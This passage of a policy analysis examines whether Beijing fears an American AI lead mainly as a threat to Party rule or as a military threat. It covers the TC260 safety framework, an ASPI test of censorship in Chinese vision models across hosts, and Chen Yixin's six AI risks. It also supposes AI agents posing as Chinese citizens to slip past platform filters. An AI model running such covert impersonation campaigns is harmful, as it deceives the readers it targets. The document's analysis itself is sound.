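The binding rules deal mainly with content. The AI Safety Governance Framework contains a broader official list of dangers. The standards committee TC260 writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and has updated it every September since 2024. The framework has no legal force, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the Chinese law professor Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may apply to companies.

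In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, added material on job losses, AI that helps terrorists make weapons, the loss of human control, and open-weight models, which criminals could retrain for harmful purposes. The document covers nearly thirty risks but does not show how the Party ranks them. They note that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and they expect that to continue. They also think the framework is written mostly for Chinese regulators and companies. If so, it is better evidence of official thinking than a white paper written for foreigners would be.

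TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, criticizes both closed and open models. The maker of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair all the copies. The criticism applies to Chinese models too, but most of the best closed models are American, so in practice the complaint about opacity is largely about American models.

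Two other passages bear on a foreign lead. One accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services. The other warns that the uneven development of AI is upsetting the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. The first treats the leader's advantage as a supply problem and the second as a hacking problem, both dangers to the state in general. Neither describes it as a threat to the Party's rule, although both were written for the agency that censors the internet.

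### Testing the censorship in Chinese models

ASPI's researchers also tested whether Chinese models behave as the rules require. Because earlier studies had mostly examined text, they used 160 images on 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, plus three control groups of 10 to 20 images each. They asked each model to describe an image and explain its likely context and meaning. They did this in English, Simplified Chinese (standard on the mainland) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), and ran every test three times.

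The researchers compared four Chinese models, DeepSeek VL2, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 VL, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Z.ai's GLM 4.5V, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Qwen and GLM, they also compared the developer's international service with an American company's service running the same model.

Both models answered far more prompts on an American host than on a Chinese one. Through Alibaba's service, Qwen responded to fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images. It also rejected 15% of the control prompts, which were mostly about protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. On the American host, it answered all the control prompts and 98% of the sensitive prompts in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. GLM answered none of the prompts about Party leaders or Uyghur protests through Z.ai's own service, but nearly all of them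 on an American host.

The censorship has at least two layers. Most of the refusals come from filters around the model, which are absent when someone else runs it. Qwen's remaining refusals in Chinese probably come from its weights, which are part of every copy.

Censorship also takes less visible forms than refusal. Ernie and DeepSeek answered almost every prompt but tended to leave out words such as "crackdown" when they described Tiananmen images. When asked in English about a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, Ernie mentioned persecution by the Chinese government, but when asked in Simplified Chinese, it warned the user to resist "the infiltration of cults".

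The study has weaknesses. ASPI receives funding from the Australian government, advises it on defence and has long criticised Beijing, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for the study. The researchers told each model its name and developer, which may have made its answers more cautious. Some omissions may reflect gaps in the training data or, in DeepSeek's case, the model's small size, and ChatGPT's answers were cautious too. The researchers could not use servers reserved for customers in China, so the figures do not measure what people there see. The comparison between hosts is stronger than the rest, since the same model gave such different results. It implies, awkwardly for the Party, that much of its control over a model depends on controlling whoever runs it.

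### Three cases at the border

China's border controls on the internet work best against closed American models. A service such as ChatGPT runs on its owner's computers, so users in China have to reach it through international links that China filters. Encryption stops the filters from reading the answers, so China cannot remove a paragraph about Tiananmen and let a recipe through. It blocks the whole service instead. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve users in China, which makes the block easier to maintain.

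Some people get past the blocks with virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection leads. China Digital Times' *【网络民议】“我过互联网这关的方法就是禁评* (2026), a collection of Chinese internet users' comments on Xi's speech, mentions a crackdown on such tools since September 2026. A determined minority will probably always get past the blocks, but the Party has lived with that minority for two decades, and a better chatbot does not obviously make it more dangerous. Blocking a foreign model cannot affect how anyone outside China uses it, including to break into Chinese networks.

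China's internet filters can slow the first download of an American open-weight model, but they can't stop people from using it afterwards, because it runs without a connection to the outside world. Someone can also carry it into the country on a disk and copy it without limit. The state then has to rely on its power over people and companies. A business that offers the model to the public must register it and pass the required tests. Under a 2024 version of the technical standard for these services, providers who build on another company's model were to choose a registered one. Private users, such as a student running the model at home, are much harder to find.

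An official from the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular testing for polluted training data and for back doors in open-source components. In a television interview that 华侨网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said that version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models.

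For now the danger to the Party is small. Chinese open-weight models are better than American ones, so few people in China have a reason to run an American one except to get uncensored answers, and they can get those from a modified Chinese model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a copy of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to discuss topics China censors. An open-weight model that doesn't follow the Party's rules may well be one that a Chinese company built, so the danger depends little on an American lead.

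An AI agent carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Suppose a foreign intelligence service set thousands of agents abroad to write complaints about local officials, each in the voice of a different Chinese citizen. If the agents posted on foreign sites, China's border filters would keep most Chinese readers from seeing the posts. But if they used bought or stolen accounts on Chinese platforms and connected through computers inside China, their posts would look like domestic traffic and the filters could not stop them.

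The fear has some basis. Reuters reported in 2024 that the CIA had begun using fake online identities in 2019 to spread damaging stories about Xi's government on Chinese social media. A small team did that work, and AI agents could do far more of it. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that "hostile forces" were using generative AI to fabricate political rumours "at low cost and in large quantities", as quoted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He listed the danger to political security first among six risks from AI. He names no particular campaign in the quoted passage, and his ministry benefits from alarm about such threats.

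China makes platforms responsible for stopping such posts. They must verify users' identities, and they use both software and people to remove forbidden material. According to Ryan and colleagues, AI now handles much of the removal and can delete a post within seconds, while human reviewers supply the political judgement that the software lacks. One news platform said it blocked more than 930,000 low-quality AI-written items in 2024, according to a report by a Chinese government research institute translated in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

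Spam of that kind is easy to recognise. An AI agent is harder to detect if it posts gradually, writes like a real pensioner in Henan, avoids banned words and raises a true grievance. Stricter filters would also silence real pensioners, whose complaints the Party uses to find out what is going wrong, so the censors' software would have to distinguish the agent's posts from real complaints. Its accuracy would depend partly on whether China's models could keep up with the models writing the posts. A large American lead could therefore weaken the Party's control of public opinion even if no Chinese citizen ever used an American chatbot.

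## How Chinese officials and scholars read AlphaGo, ChatGPT and Claude Mythos

Three foreign AI systems have jolted China in the past decade: AlphaGo in 2016, ChatGPT in 2022 and Claude Mythos in 2026. Each led Chinese officials and scholars to explain what it meant for their country. They could judge it by its possible effect on the Party's hold on power (a regime reading) or on the military balance (a military reading), or treat it as part of a race for technology and markets.

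### AlphaGo and the national plan

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built AlphaGo, a program that played the ancient Chinese board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to nil in the Chinese town of Wuzhen.

In their reading of AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American power and "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities", according to Xiao (2025), quoted by Patell and Guest (2026) in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Patell and Guest use the finding to show that a rival may assume a government is behind a laboratory even when the two have little to do with each other. They add that the assumption is not foolish, because the US government can buy what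 it needs from independent companies and has already awarded military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

If Chinese officials still think this way, the American lead will look larger to them, because they will count every laboratory's best model as a tool of the American state. Xiao's finding is weaker evidence of what the Party feared, because military researchers study military power as their job and do not speak for the leadership.

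A leaked directive telling Chinese websites not to stream Ke Jie's match live was the only visible sign of political nervousness. Google had withdrawn its search engine from mainland China in 2010 after a dispute over censorship, so the censors may have objected more to publicity for Google than to AlphaGo.

Less than two months after the match, the State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition, said that China was still behind the developed countries, and set a goal of leading the world by 2030. AlphaGo was only one influence on the plan. The State Council had already listed AI as a priority in July 2015, and the Obama administration had published its own AI plans in October 2016. The plan also said that AI would help keep society stable, partly by detecting changes in the public mood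 early. In 2017, the government therefore expected AI to strengthen the Party's control.

### ChatGPT and the double alarm

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and this time Chinese officials worried about ideology from the start. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, analyses the episode as a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to make itself safer leave the other feeling less safe. In his account, ChatGPT's success made the Chinese side anxious about losing ground in technology and strategy, and about ideological and regime security. The government responded to both worries by regulating generative AI while building up China's own. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then alarmed the United States, and the race intensified.

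The events of early 2023 fit this account. In February, China Daily warned on social media that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation, and Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told the Chinese companies Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT. On 11 April the Cyberspace Administration published its strict draft rules. On 28 April the Politburo, which outranks the regulators, called first for the development of general AI and an environment that encouraged innovation, and then for attention to the risks.

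Both worries arose from the same event, so their timing cannot show which was stronger. The state's later actions are better evidence. If fear for ideology had dominated, the government could have kept chatbots out of public use. Instead, in August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread the technology through the economy and daily life. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists its six areas as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The government area includes public safety and control of the internet. Officials evidently believed they could keep Chinese chatbots under control, though that does not show how they would view a foreign model beyond their reach.

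Chinese scholars differed over what mattered most about ChatGPT. *A Reshaped World?*, by scholars at Huaqiao University, treats leadership in AI as a source of international power, because the leading country can set standards, raise its productivity and control information. Only control of information bears directly on the Party's rule.

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on International Security*, focus on cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to change what a rival's people and leaders believe and how they make decisions. They argue that generative AI changes it in two ways:

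- Cheap tools produce large amounts of material quickly, which makes any state or group that uses them more effective.
- The material can change faster than human writers could change it, and it pollutes the supply of information for a long time.

They conclude that this new kind of cognitive warfare will deepen hostility between states and increase the risk of conflict. They use ChatGPT as their example of technical progress, but their argument does not depend on an American lead, because cheap propaganda tools would endanger the Party even if the best ones were Chinese. China could also use such tools itself.

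### First reactions to Claude Mythos

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and restricted access to it, 澎湃新闻's *网络安全防护方式迎变化，业界聚焦AI时代新机遇* (2026) reported that people in China's cybersecurity industry thought the old approach of finding flaws and then patching them would no longer work. They also expected demand for their services to grow strongly.

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, gave a speech in June about building a "Chinese Mythos". According to 新浪网's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), 360 released an AI agent that finds software flaws and an automated system for defending networks. It also announced cooperation with Chinese suppliers, including the chip designer Phytium and the operating-system maker Kylin. Zhou wanted China to have the same capability as Mythos, but he also had products to sell, so his alarm is weak evidence of how dangerous he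 thought Mythos was.

Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, was more concerned with exclusion. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think-tank in Beijing. The American and British governments and companies such as Amazon, Apple and Google were among those with access to the model, a group Li called "an exclusive AI club". Members would have a tool powerful enough to penetrate other countries' banks, power grids, telecommunications and defence systems. Li argued that China's national security would be in grave danger if others cut it off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards.

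Li then described the same event as an opportunity for China to break Western monopolies and show that it could govern AI better than the United States. The article does not mention any danger to the Party's rule. This omission is weak evidence, because Li was writing in English for foreign readers and had little reason to admit such a fear. The article still matters because it came from CICIR, a think-tank that China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* describes as having direct ties to the Ministry of State Security. The head of that ministry later produced the most detailed official account of the dangers of AI.

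### Chen Yixin's six risks

That minister, Chen Yixin, published his article on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about AI.

In his opening paragraph, which Caixin (2026) reproduced, Chen describes AI as the main battleground of global technological competition and a new field of rivalry between great powers. He then summarises Xi's instructions under eight headings. In Cowhig's translation, the first treats AI as a strategic industry and the second calls for self-reliance, with innovation as the driving force and security as the minimum requirement. Chen lists the risks after these instructions. The Chinese financial news site JRJ (2026) published his list in *AI Development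 Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges*.

| Order | Risk, in Chen's terms | What he describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systemic effects on political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written material and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up antagonism |
| 2 | A disruptive upgrade of cyber attack and defence | AI finds flaws, links them into attacks and carries out complex hacking, which endangers critical infrastructure |
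| 3 | Espionage and leaks on a larger scale | Foreign agencies collect data with AI, while Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign products |
| 4 | Monopolies that worsen the imbalance in technology | Countries with an advantage use blacklists, export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back |
| 5 | A structural shock to social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions outpace laws and regulators |
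| 6 | A fundamental change in military struggle | The side with better algorithms for sensing, judging and striking gains the initiative in battle |

The order of Chen's passages and some of the wording support a regime-security reading. Chen describes a direct threat only in the first passage, where the threat is to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" in Martin's translation. Military risk comes last. But political security comes first partly by convention under the holistic approach.

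Neither the length of the passages nor Chen's adjectives follow the order. In JRJ's text, the passages run from roughly 150 to 210 Chinese characters, with the one on hacking the longest and those on monopolies and war the shortest. Chen calls the change in warfare "fundamental" and the effect on political security only "systemic".

The first risk does not depend on an American lead. Chen introduces it by noting that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and that models there were processing over 140 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. He is describing cheap, widely used generative AI, and hostile forces could produce the same rumours with a Chinese open-weight model.

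In the passage on hacking, Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI systems attack and defend against one another. He does not allege that anyone used either model against China. He returns to the American advantage in the passage on monopolies, where he accuses "relevant countries" of exploiting their strengths in basic theory, model design and computing power.

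Chen therefore connects AI with danger to the Party, and the American lead with danger to infrastructure and technological development. In his passage on Mythos, he does not explicitly connect the American lead with danger to the Party, though an official trained in the doctrine could easily do so.

Other governments share Chen's concern about hacking but not the Party's fears for its rule. According to Martin, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that frontier AI could reshape cyber operations within months. Concern about hacking alone could therefore explain why Mythos worried Beijing. Chen also avoids discussing China's own cyberattacks, which Beijing routinely denies.

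China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists Chen's domestic proposals, which are closer coordination between departments, stricter security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, new laws, and more research on chips and software. Abroad, he wants fair and open international rules and an end to technological barriers. Of the proposals the article reports, research on chips and software would do most to reduce the American lead, by helping China catch up.

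### What Chen put first in earlier articles

Chen's earlier articles show that he has not always presented technology in the same way.

| Date | Subject | Danger he called the greatest or put first | How he presented AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Digital security | Attacks on critical infrastructure | A tool of cognitive warfare |
| September 2025 | Cybersecurity | Foreign suppression of China's technology industry | The leader of a technological revolution |
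| April 2026 | National security as a whole | Subversion of Party rule | A field of great-power rivalry and a change in warfare |
| September 2026 | AI | Threats to political security | The source of all six risks |

Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* quotes Chen's 2023 article in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine as saying that "our biggest hidden risk" was an attack on critical information infrastructure. He warned of transport disruption, chaos in financial markets and power cuts. He called online rumours the most prevalent danger and listed AI-driven cognitive warfare among the threats, but did not describe either as the biggest. Chen put infrastructure first even though the article appeared in the year after ChatGPT's release, when he might have been expected to emphasise ideology.

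A year later Chen published an article on the tenth anniversary of the holistic approach. According to the summary published with the translation, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, he called for greater technological self-reliance and better ways of countering foreign sanctions.

In September 2025 Chen wrote again in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, reports that he saw other countries' efforts to suppress China's technology industry and block its international cooperation as the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity. He also warned of political infiltration, cyberattacks, espionage and terrorism. So he treated containment as a greater danger than subversion, even in a magazine published by China's internet censors.

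*Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026) appeared in April 2026 in *Qiushi*, which carries more authority. It calls for six struggles: against subversion, hegemonism, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockades. The full Chinese text repeats the white paper's instruction to put political security first and tells officials to guard against colour revolutions.

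Chen does not mention AI in the passage on subversion. When discussing the struggle against blockades, he calls for progress in AI and in key technologies that other countries could withhold. In his survey of world affairs, he writes that technological competition between great powers has reached the stage of "close-quarters combat". His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where AI was used to combine intelligence, support decisions, identify targets, assist combat operations and shape opinion. All but the last are military uses in a narrow sense. Chen thinks they show AI's enormous influence on the future of war and even of civilisation.

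MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) emphasised the article's passage on military AI. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) noted that the article listed subversion first among six threats and technological competition last, though in Trivium's view the Iran war had also made military AI more urgent for Beijing. The two accounts are compatible, because Chen ranked subversion first but discussed AI mainly as a weapon and as a technology that rivals could deny to China. This is good evidence against the claim that Chinese officials always see AI primarily as a danger to the Party.

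Several things might explain why political security led the list five months later. Chen was writing only about AI, for a magazine concerned with online content, and generative AI had become part of daily life. The war in Iran was also less recent. Mythos is a poor explanation because it appears under hacking rather than political security.

In the *Qiushi* article, Chen also says he wants to find serious dangers while they are still small, and to move national security work from reacting after the event towards "early warning, rapid response, and proactive shaping", in Trivium China's translation. Trivium took the phrase as a sign that Beijing would keep building leverage over other countries. The measures Chen lists include harsher action against infiltration, stronger precautions, dialogue between governments and a larger role in international security. He also wants his ministry to use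 more AI. None of this amounts to a call for action against foreign laboratories.

### Whether Chen was describing his own job

As minister of state security, Chen has professional reasons to warn about subversion, and he may have started the list of six risks in his September 2026 article with his own responsibilities. Political subversion, hacking and espionage come first, and all three are close to his ministry's work. Trade restrictions, social regulation and war, which come next, are mainly the business of other departments.

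This makes the order weak evidence of what the whole leadership fears. But his job was the same when he chose infrastructure in 2023, containment in 2025 and military AI in April 2026, so the objection cannot explain why his choice changed. Nor does it explain why Li, at a think-tank tied to the ministry, wrote mainly about exclusion and technological power.

Chen's position also makes his views more relevant to preventive action. If Beijing ever considered covertly sabotaging an American laboratory, the Ministry of State Security would probably help assess the threat and might have to carry out the operation. The Party leadership would make the decision, but the ministry's assessment would matter more than an economic planner's.

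### Officials who saw competition or opportunity

Officials responsible for industry describe AI differently. A month after publishing Chen's article, *Qiushi* published *Accurately Grasp the Frontier of AI Development and the Competitive Landscape* (2026) by Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Yu cites Xi's view that AI is a major driver of a new technological and industrial revolution, and treats China's ability to take advantage of that revolution as the strategic question.

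Xi emphasised human control of AI and fair access to it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026. According to *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Controllability* (Xinhua, 2026), he said AI should be a trusted tool that always remains under human control, and he proposed laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency plans to prevent misuse. He also objected to countries that stretch the concept of national security and put their own security above that of others, a complaint Chen repeated in September. A Caixin headline reported that Xi proposed cooperation on open-source AI to the BRICS countries on the day Chen's six risks appeared.

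Both speeches were aimed at foreign governments, and a leader trying to win them over would not dwell on threats to his own rule. Xi's instructions to the Politburo in April 2025 are better evidence. In the passage that Huazhong University of Science and Technology reprinted alongside Chen's *Qiushi* article, he called for self-reliance, practical applications and "beneficial, safe and fair" AI development, without mentioning hostile forces or the Party's survival.

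A foreign advance is easier to treat as competition when catching up seems possible. DeepSeek's success came about two years after ChatGPT, and GLM-5.3 followed Mythos within half a year. In each case the state or Chinese companies responded by building their own systems and had good reason to expect this to work. Officials might react very differently to a lead they did not expect China to close.

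Some Chinese scholars also doubt that competition in AI must lead to conflict. In *Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?*, Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, challenges the theory that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. She accepts that AI strengthens armies and intensifies the struggle over technology, standards and public narratives. But she argues that shared supply chains, common dangers and ties between researchers restrain China and the United States, and she calls the result "symbiotic competition". She advises China to improve its own technology, take part in international governance and gain lasting advantages within this relationship. Export controls and closed models weaken some of the ties she relies on, so Chen's and Li's complaints about them matter beyond trade.

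## What the regime reading adds to a military one

To judge a threat, a government has to estimate another state's capability (what it could do) and intent (what it wants to do). Britain has more nuclear weapons than North Korea, but only North Korea's weapons alarm American officials, because they trust the British government and distrust the North Korean one.

The military and regime readings of an American AI lead both involve these two estimates, but the military reading concerns defeat in war, while the regime reading concerns the Party losing its hold on the population. The Party's doctrine adds something beyond the ordinary fear of losing a war only if the two readings sometimes lead to different conclusions.

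### Power, threat and ideology

Realists explain the behaviour of states mainly by their relative power. Their best argument is that a government can't be sure what a foreign leader intends, and the next leader may want something else, whereas armies and factories are visible and change slowly. A cautious government therefore prepares for what a rival could do. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern realist, expected states to balance against the strongest power whatever its form of government. On his theory, a democratic China would fear a large American AI lead about as much as the present one does.

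In Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, how threatening a state seems depends on its power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. This can explain why most rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union. In *The origins of alliances*, Walt studied the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states were more likely to unite against a threatening power than to side with it. Ideology and foreign aid had relatively little effect on their choice of allies. On this theory, Beijing would fear an American AI lead partly because American forces operate close to China and because hacking is an offensive capability. One-party rule would matter mainly by making Chinese officials quicker to see hostility.

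The political scientists Mark Haas and John Owen give ideology a much larger role. Haas uses "ideological distance" for the gap between two leaderships' principles for organising politics at home, and argues that a wide gap increases fear in three ways:

- The success of a rival system abroad encourages people at home who want the same system, so rulers fear subversion by example.
- Leaders expect governments with opposed principles to become enemies eventually, even if relations are good now.
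- The two sides misread each other's signals because they understand political ideas differently.

Owen adds that ideological movements cross borders. A ruler may fear that domestic sympathisers would help a foreign rival, and so see foreign and domestic enemies as one. The Party makes almost the same claim about hostile forces in its doctrine.

The end of the Cold War is good evidence for the ideological theory. In Moscow in 1988, President Ronald Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to reform its politics. The Sino-Soviet split is the obvious counterexample. China and the Soviet Union were both communist, yet they fought on their border in 1969, and China then moved closer to the capitalist United States. The theory's defenders reply that Moscow and Beijing had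 come to disagree about communism. That is true, but the theory becomes hard to refute if its supporters measure ideological distance only after a quarrel.

Walt's finding is less of a problem for Haas and Owen than it seems, because he was explaining how governments choose allies. A government can choose allies for strategic reasons and still fear their ideas. In the 1980s, for example, China cooperated with the United States against the Soviet Union while the Party campaigned at home against "spiritual pollution" from the West.

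All three theories predict that Beijing will fear an American lead, since the United States is the strongest state, has forces near China and is a democracy. Chinese officials' fear therefore cannot show which theory is right, but the specific dangers they fear are more informative.

### What 140 military articles show

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* is the most systematic study of what Chinese specialists have written about AI and war. It covers all 140 articles in China's largest academic database that were published between 1988 and 2022 and had both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. The articles total more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics.

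Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and its name appeared more often than those of all other countries combined. The earliest article, from 1988, described American software for military decisions and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Interest stayed low until 2015, shortly after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping its military superiority through new technology. The most cited article was about AlphaGo's military potential. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, who co-wrote it, wrote elsewhere that China could catch up gradually in mechanised forces and information networks, but that in intelligent warfare, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up".

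The writers both feared and admired the United States. They used it as a model and mostly wanted to narrow the gap, and they rarely talked of overtaking it. They asked for more investment and state support. A few were sceptical, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to China's forces.

This is strong evidence that Chinese defence specialists see a foreign lead in AI in military terms. It can't show whether the Party's security officials see it differently, because the sample only included articles with "military" in the title, which would leave out an article on AI and ideology. The articles were also public, did not state the official position, and went no later than 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

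Some of the writers thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in the practical use of military AI, and they responded by studying what those countries had done. Being behind apparently frightened them much less when the leader was not China's main rival, which fits Walt's theory well. A realist could reply that Israel and Russia are also much weaker than the United States.

### Four kinds of lead

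The United States could be ahead in some uses of AI and not in others. The table compares the likely fears of a military planner and a Party security official. No Chinese document makes this comparison, so the entries, including the timings, are inferences from the doctrine and from what AI systems can already do.

| American lead in | A military planner would fear | How soon | A Party security official would fear | How soon |
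|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and information | Forged orders and falling morale in a war over Taiwan | When war is near | Persuasive criticism, rumours and help for people organising protests | Now |
| Hacking and espionage | Stolen war plans; disabled command networks, ports and power grids | Now | Damage to censorship and surveillance systems; leaks about leaders and their families | Now |
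| Economic growth | An opponent that can outspend and outbuild China | Five years or more | An American boom that undermines the Party's claim to govern better | Several years; sooner if China's economy is weak |
| Weapons and command | Defeat in battle; nuclear forces that no longer deter | Months for software, years for new weapons | A lost war that turns the public or the army against the Party; attacks on the leaders themselves | As soon as the planner does |

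The military and regime readings differ most on persuasion. A military planner can treat propaganda as a wartime problem, but the Party has to control public opinion every day. The division between soldiers and security officials isn't strict, however, because the army belongs to the Party and its officers also have a duty to think about the regime. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, cites Chinese military commentators who worried in 2023 about the political values in Western training data and thought that Western AI systems could subtly influence users' behaviour.

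The two readings largely agree on hacking. An intruder in a telecommunications network could follow troop movements or read a Politburo member's messages. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had "a fully automatic Gatling gun". The regime reading adds a fear that stolen information will be published. Proof of a leader's hidden wealth would have little military value, but it could badly damage a party that campaigns against corruption.

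Economic growth is the slowest route to either kind of harm. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. A visible American boom would be subversion by example in Haas's sense. But if AI also caused mass unemployment in America, Chinese propagandists could cite the job losses as a warning against the American system.

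A military planner would fear a foreign lead in weapons most. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new AI capability, such as better control of drone swarms, within weeks. That is plausible for software running on existing equipment, though a new missile or submarine still takes years. For this kind of lead, the regime reading mostly adds that defeat would be worse for China's leaders than for elected ones. A democratic government that lost a war over Taiwan would probably lose the next election, while the Party's leaders might lose the whole political system and perhaps their freedom.

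The regime-security doctrine adds most to China's fear of AI-enabled persuasion, but an attack on American laboratories would do least to reduce that threat, because Chinese open-weight models can already write rumours and help organise a protest. Fear of AI-enabled hacking is a likelier motive for sabotage, because soldiers and security officials would both see an immediate danger and the most capable systems are American. But a military planner would have that motive without the doctrine.

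### Changing the lead or its owner

Suppose an American company built a chatbot that was far better than any other at discussing politics in Chinese, but useless for hacking, designing weapons or planning battles. A realist would expect the Chinese government to ignore it or treat it as a commercial problem, while Haas and Owen would expect the government to be alarmed.

China's past behaviour partly supports the regime reading. The government has blocked foreign search engines, newspapers and social networks that posed no threat to its armed forces, so it clearly fears some technologies for political reasons alone. Yet it responded with blocking, regulation and Chinese replacements, not war. The regime reading therefore widens the range of technologies that China would consider dangerous, but it does not imply that China would normally respond to them with force.

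If Russia held the lead instead, with the same systems, a military planner would have almost as much reason to worry. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and a land border of more than 4,000 kilometres with China. Good relations might reassure the planner for a while, but the two countries have been enemies before. A Party security official would worry much less, since Moscow does not want to promote free elections in China and has promised to help oppose colour revolutions.

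The official would still have some reason to worry. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin shook communist parties everywhere, including China's, because the criticism came from inside the movement. A friendly autocracy with much better AI could also spy on Chinese leaders, favour one faction over another, or threaten to withdraw technology on which China depended. Still, of all the imagined changes, this one would best distinguish the regime reading from the military one, because if Beijing feared a Russian lead nearly as much as an American one, the Party's doctrine would explain little of that fear.

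A lead could also belong to a company that its own government did not control, such as an American company that refused all military contracts and that Washington had no legal means to force. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot 2025) offers a theory of how a foreign government would judge such a company. Kot calls a technology "distinguishable" when outsiders can tell its civilian uses from its military ones. This depends both on the technology and on how far private companies in the country that holds it serve the state's aims and how closely civilian and military industries there are connected. A truly independent company should therefore worry a military planner less.

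Kot's evidence comes from the opposite case, American fear of Chinese technology. From the 1990s, Washington approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its army. As Chinese companies became harder to separate from the state and the army, American officials found this distinction harder to apply, and in October 2022 they restricted advanced chips for the whole country. Kot acknowledges that a single case is a weak basis for a general theory, but the case does fit Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers treat American companies' abilities as the state's own. Each country's specialists seem to assume that the other's companies will do what their government wants.

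An AI company's independence from Washington would reassure a Party security official even less. Document No. 9 lists foreign media and non-governmental organisations alongside embassies as sources of Western values, so the Party's fear does not depend on a foreign government giving orders. A company could offer Chinese users uncensored answers because its staff believed in free speech or because it wanted customers. Beijing would also have nobody reliable to bargain with. Washington could not promise restraint on behalf of a company it did not control, and threatening to punish Washington might not change what the company did.

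### What Beijing can cite as evidence of intent

Americans have written a good deal about what an AI lead is for, so Chinese officials don't have to infer American intentions from capabilities alone.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that "the free world must prevail over the authoritarian powers in this race". He compares this advantage to the 1991 Gulf War, in which better technology helped an American-led coalition destroy more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough.

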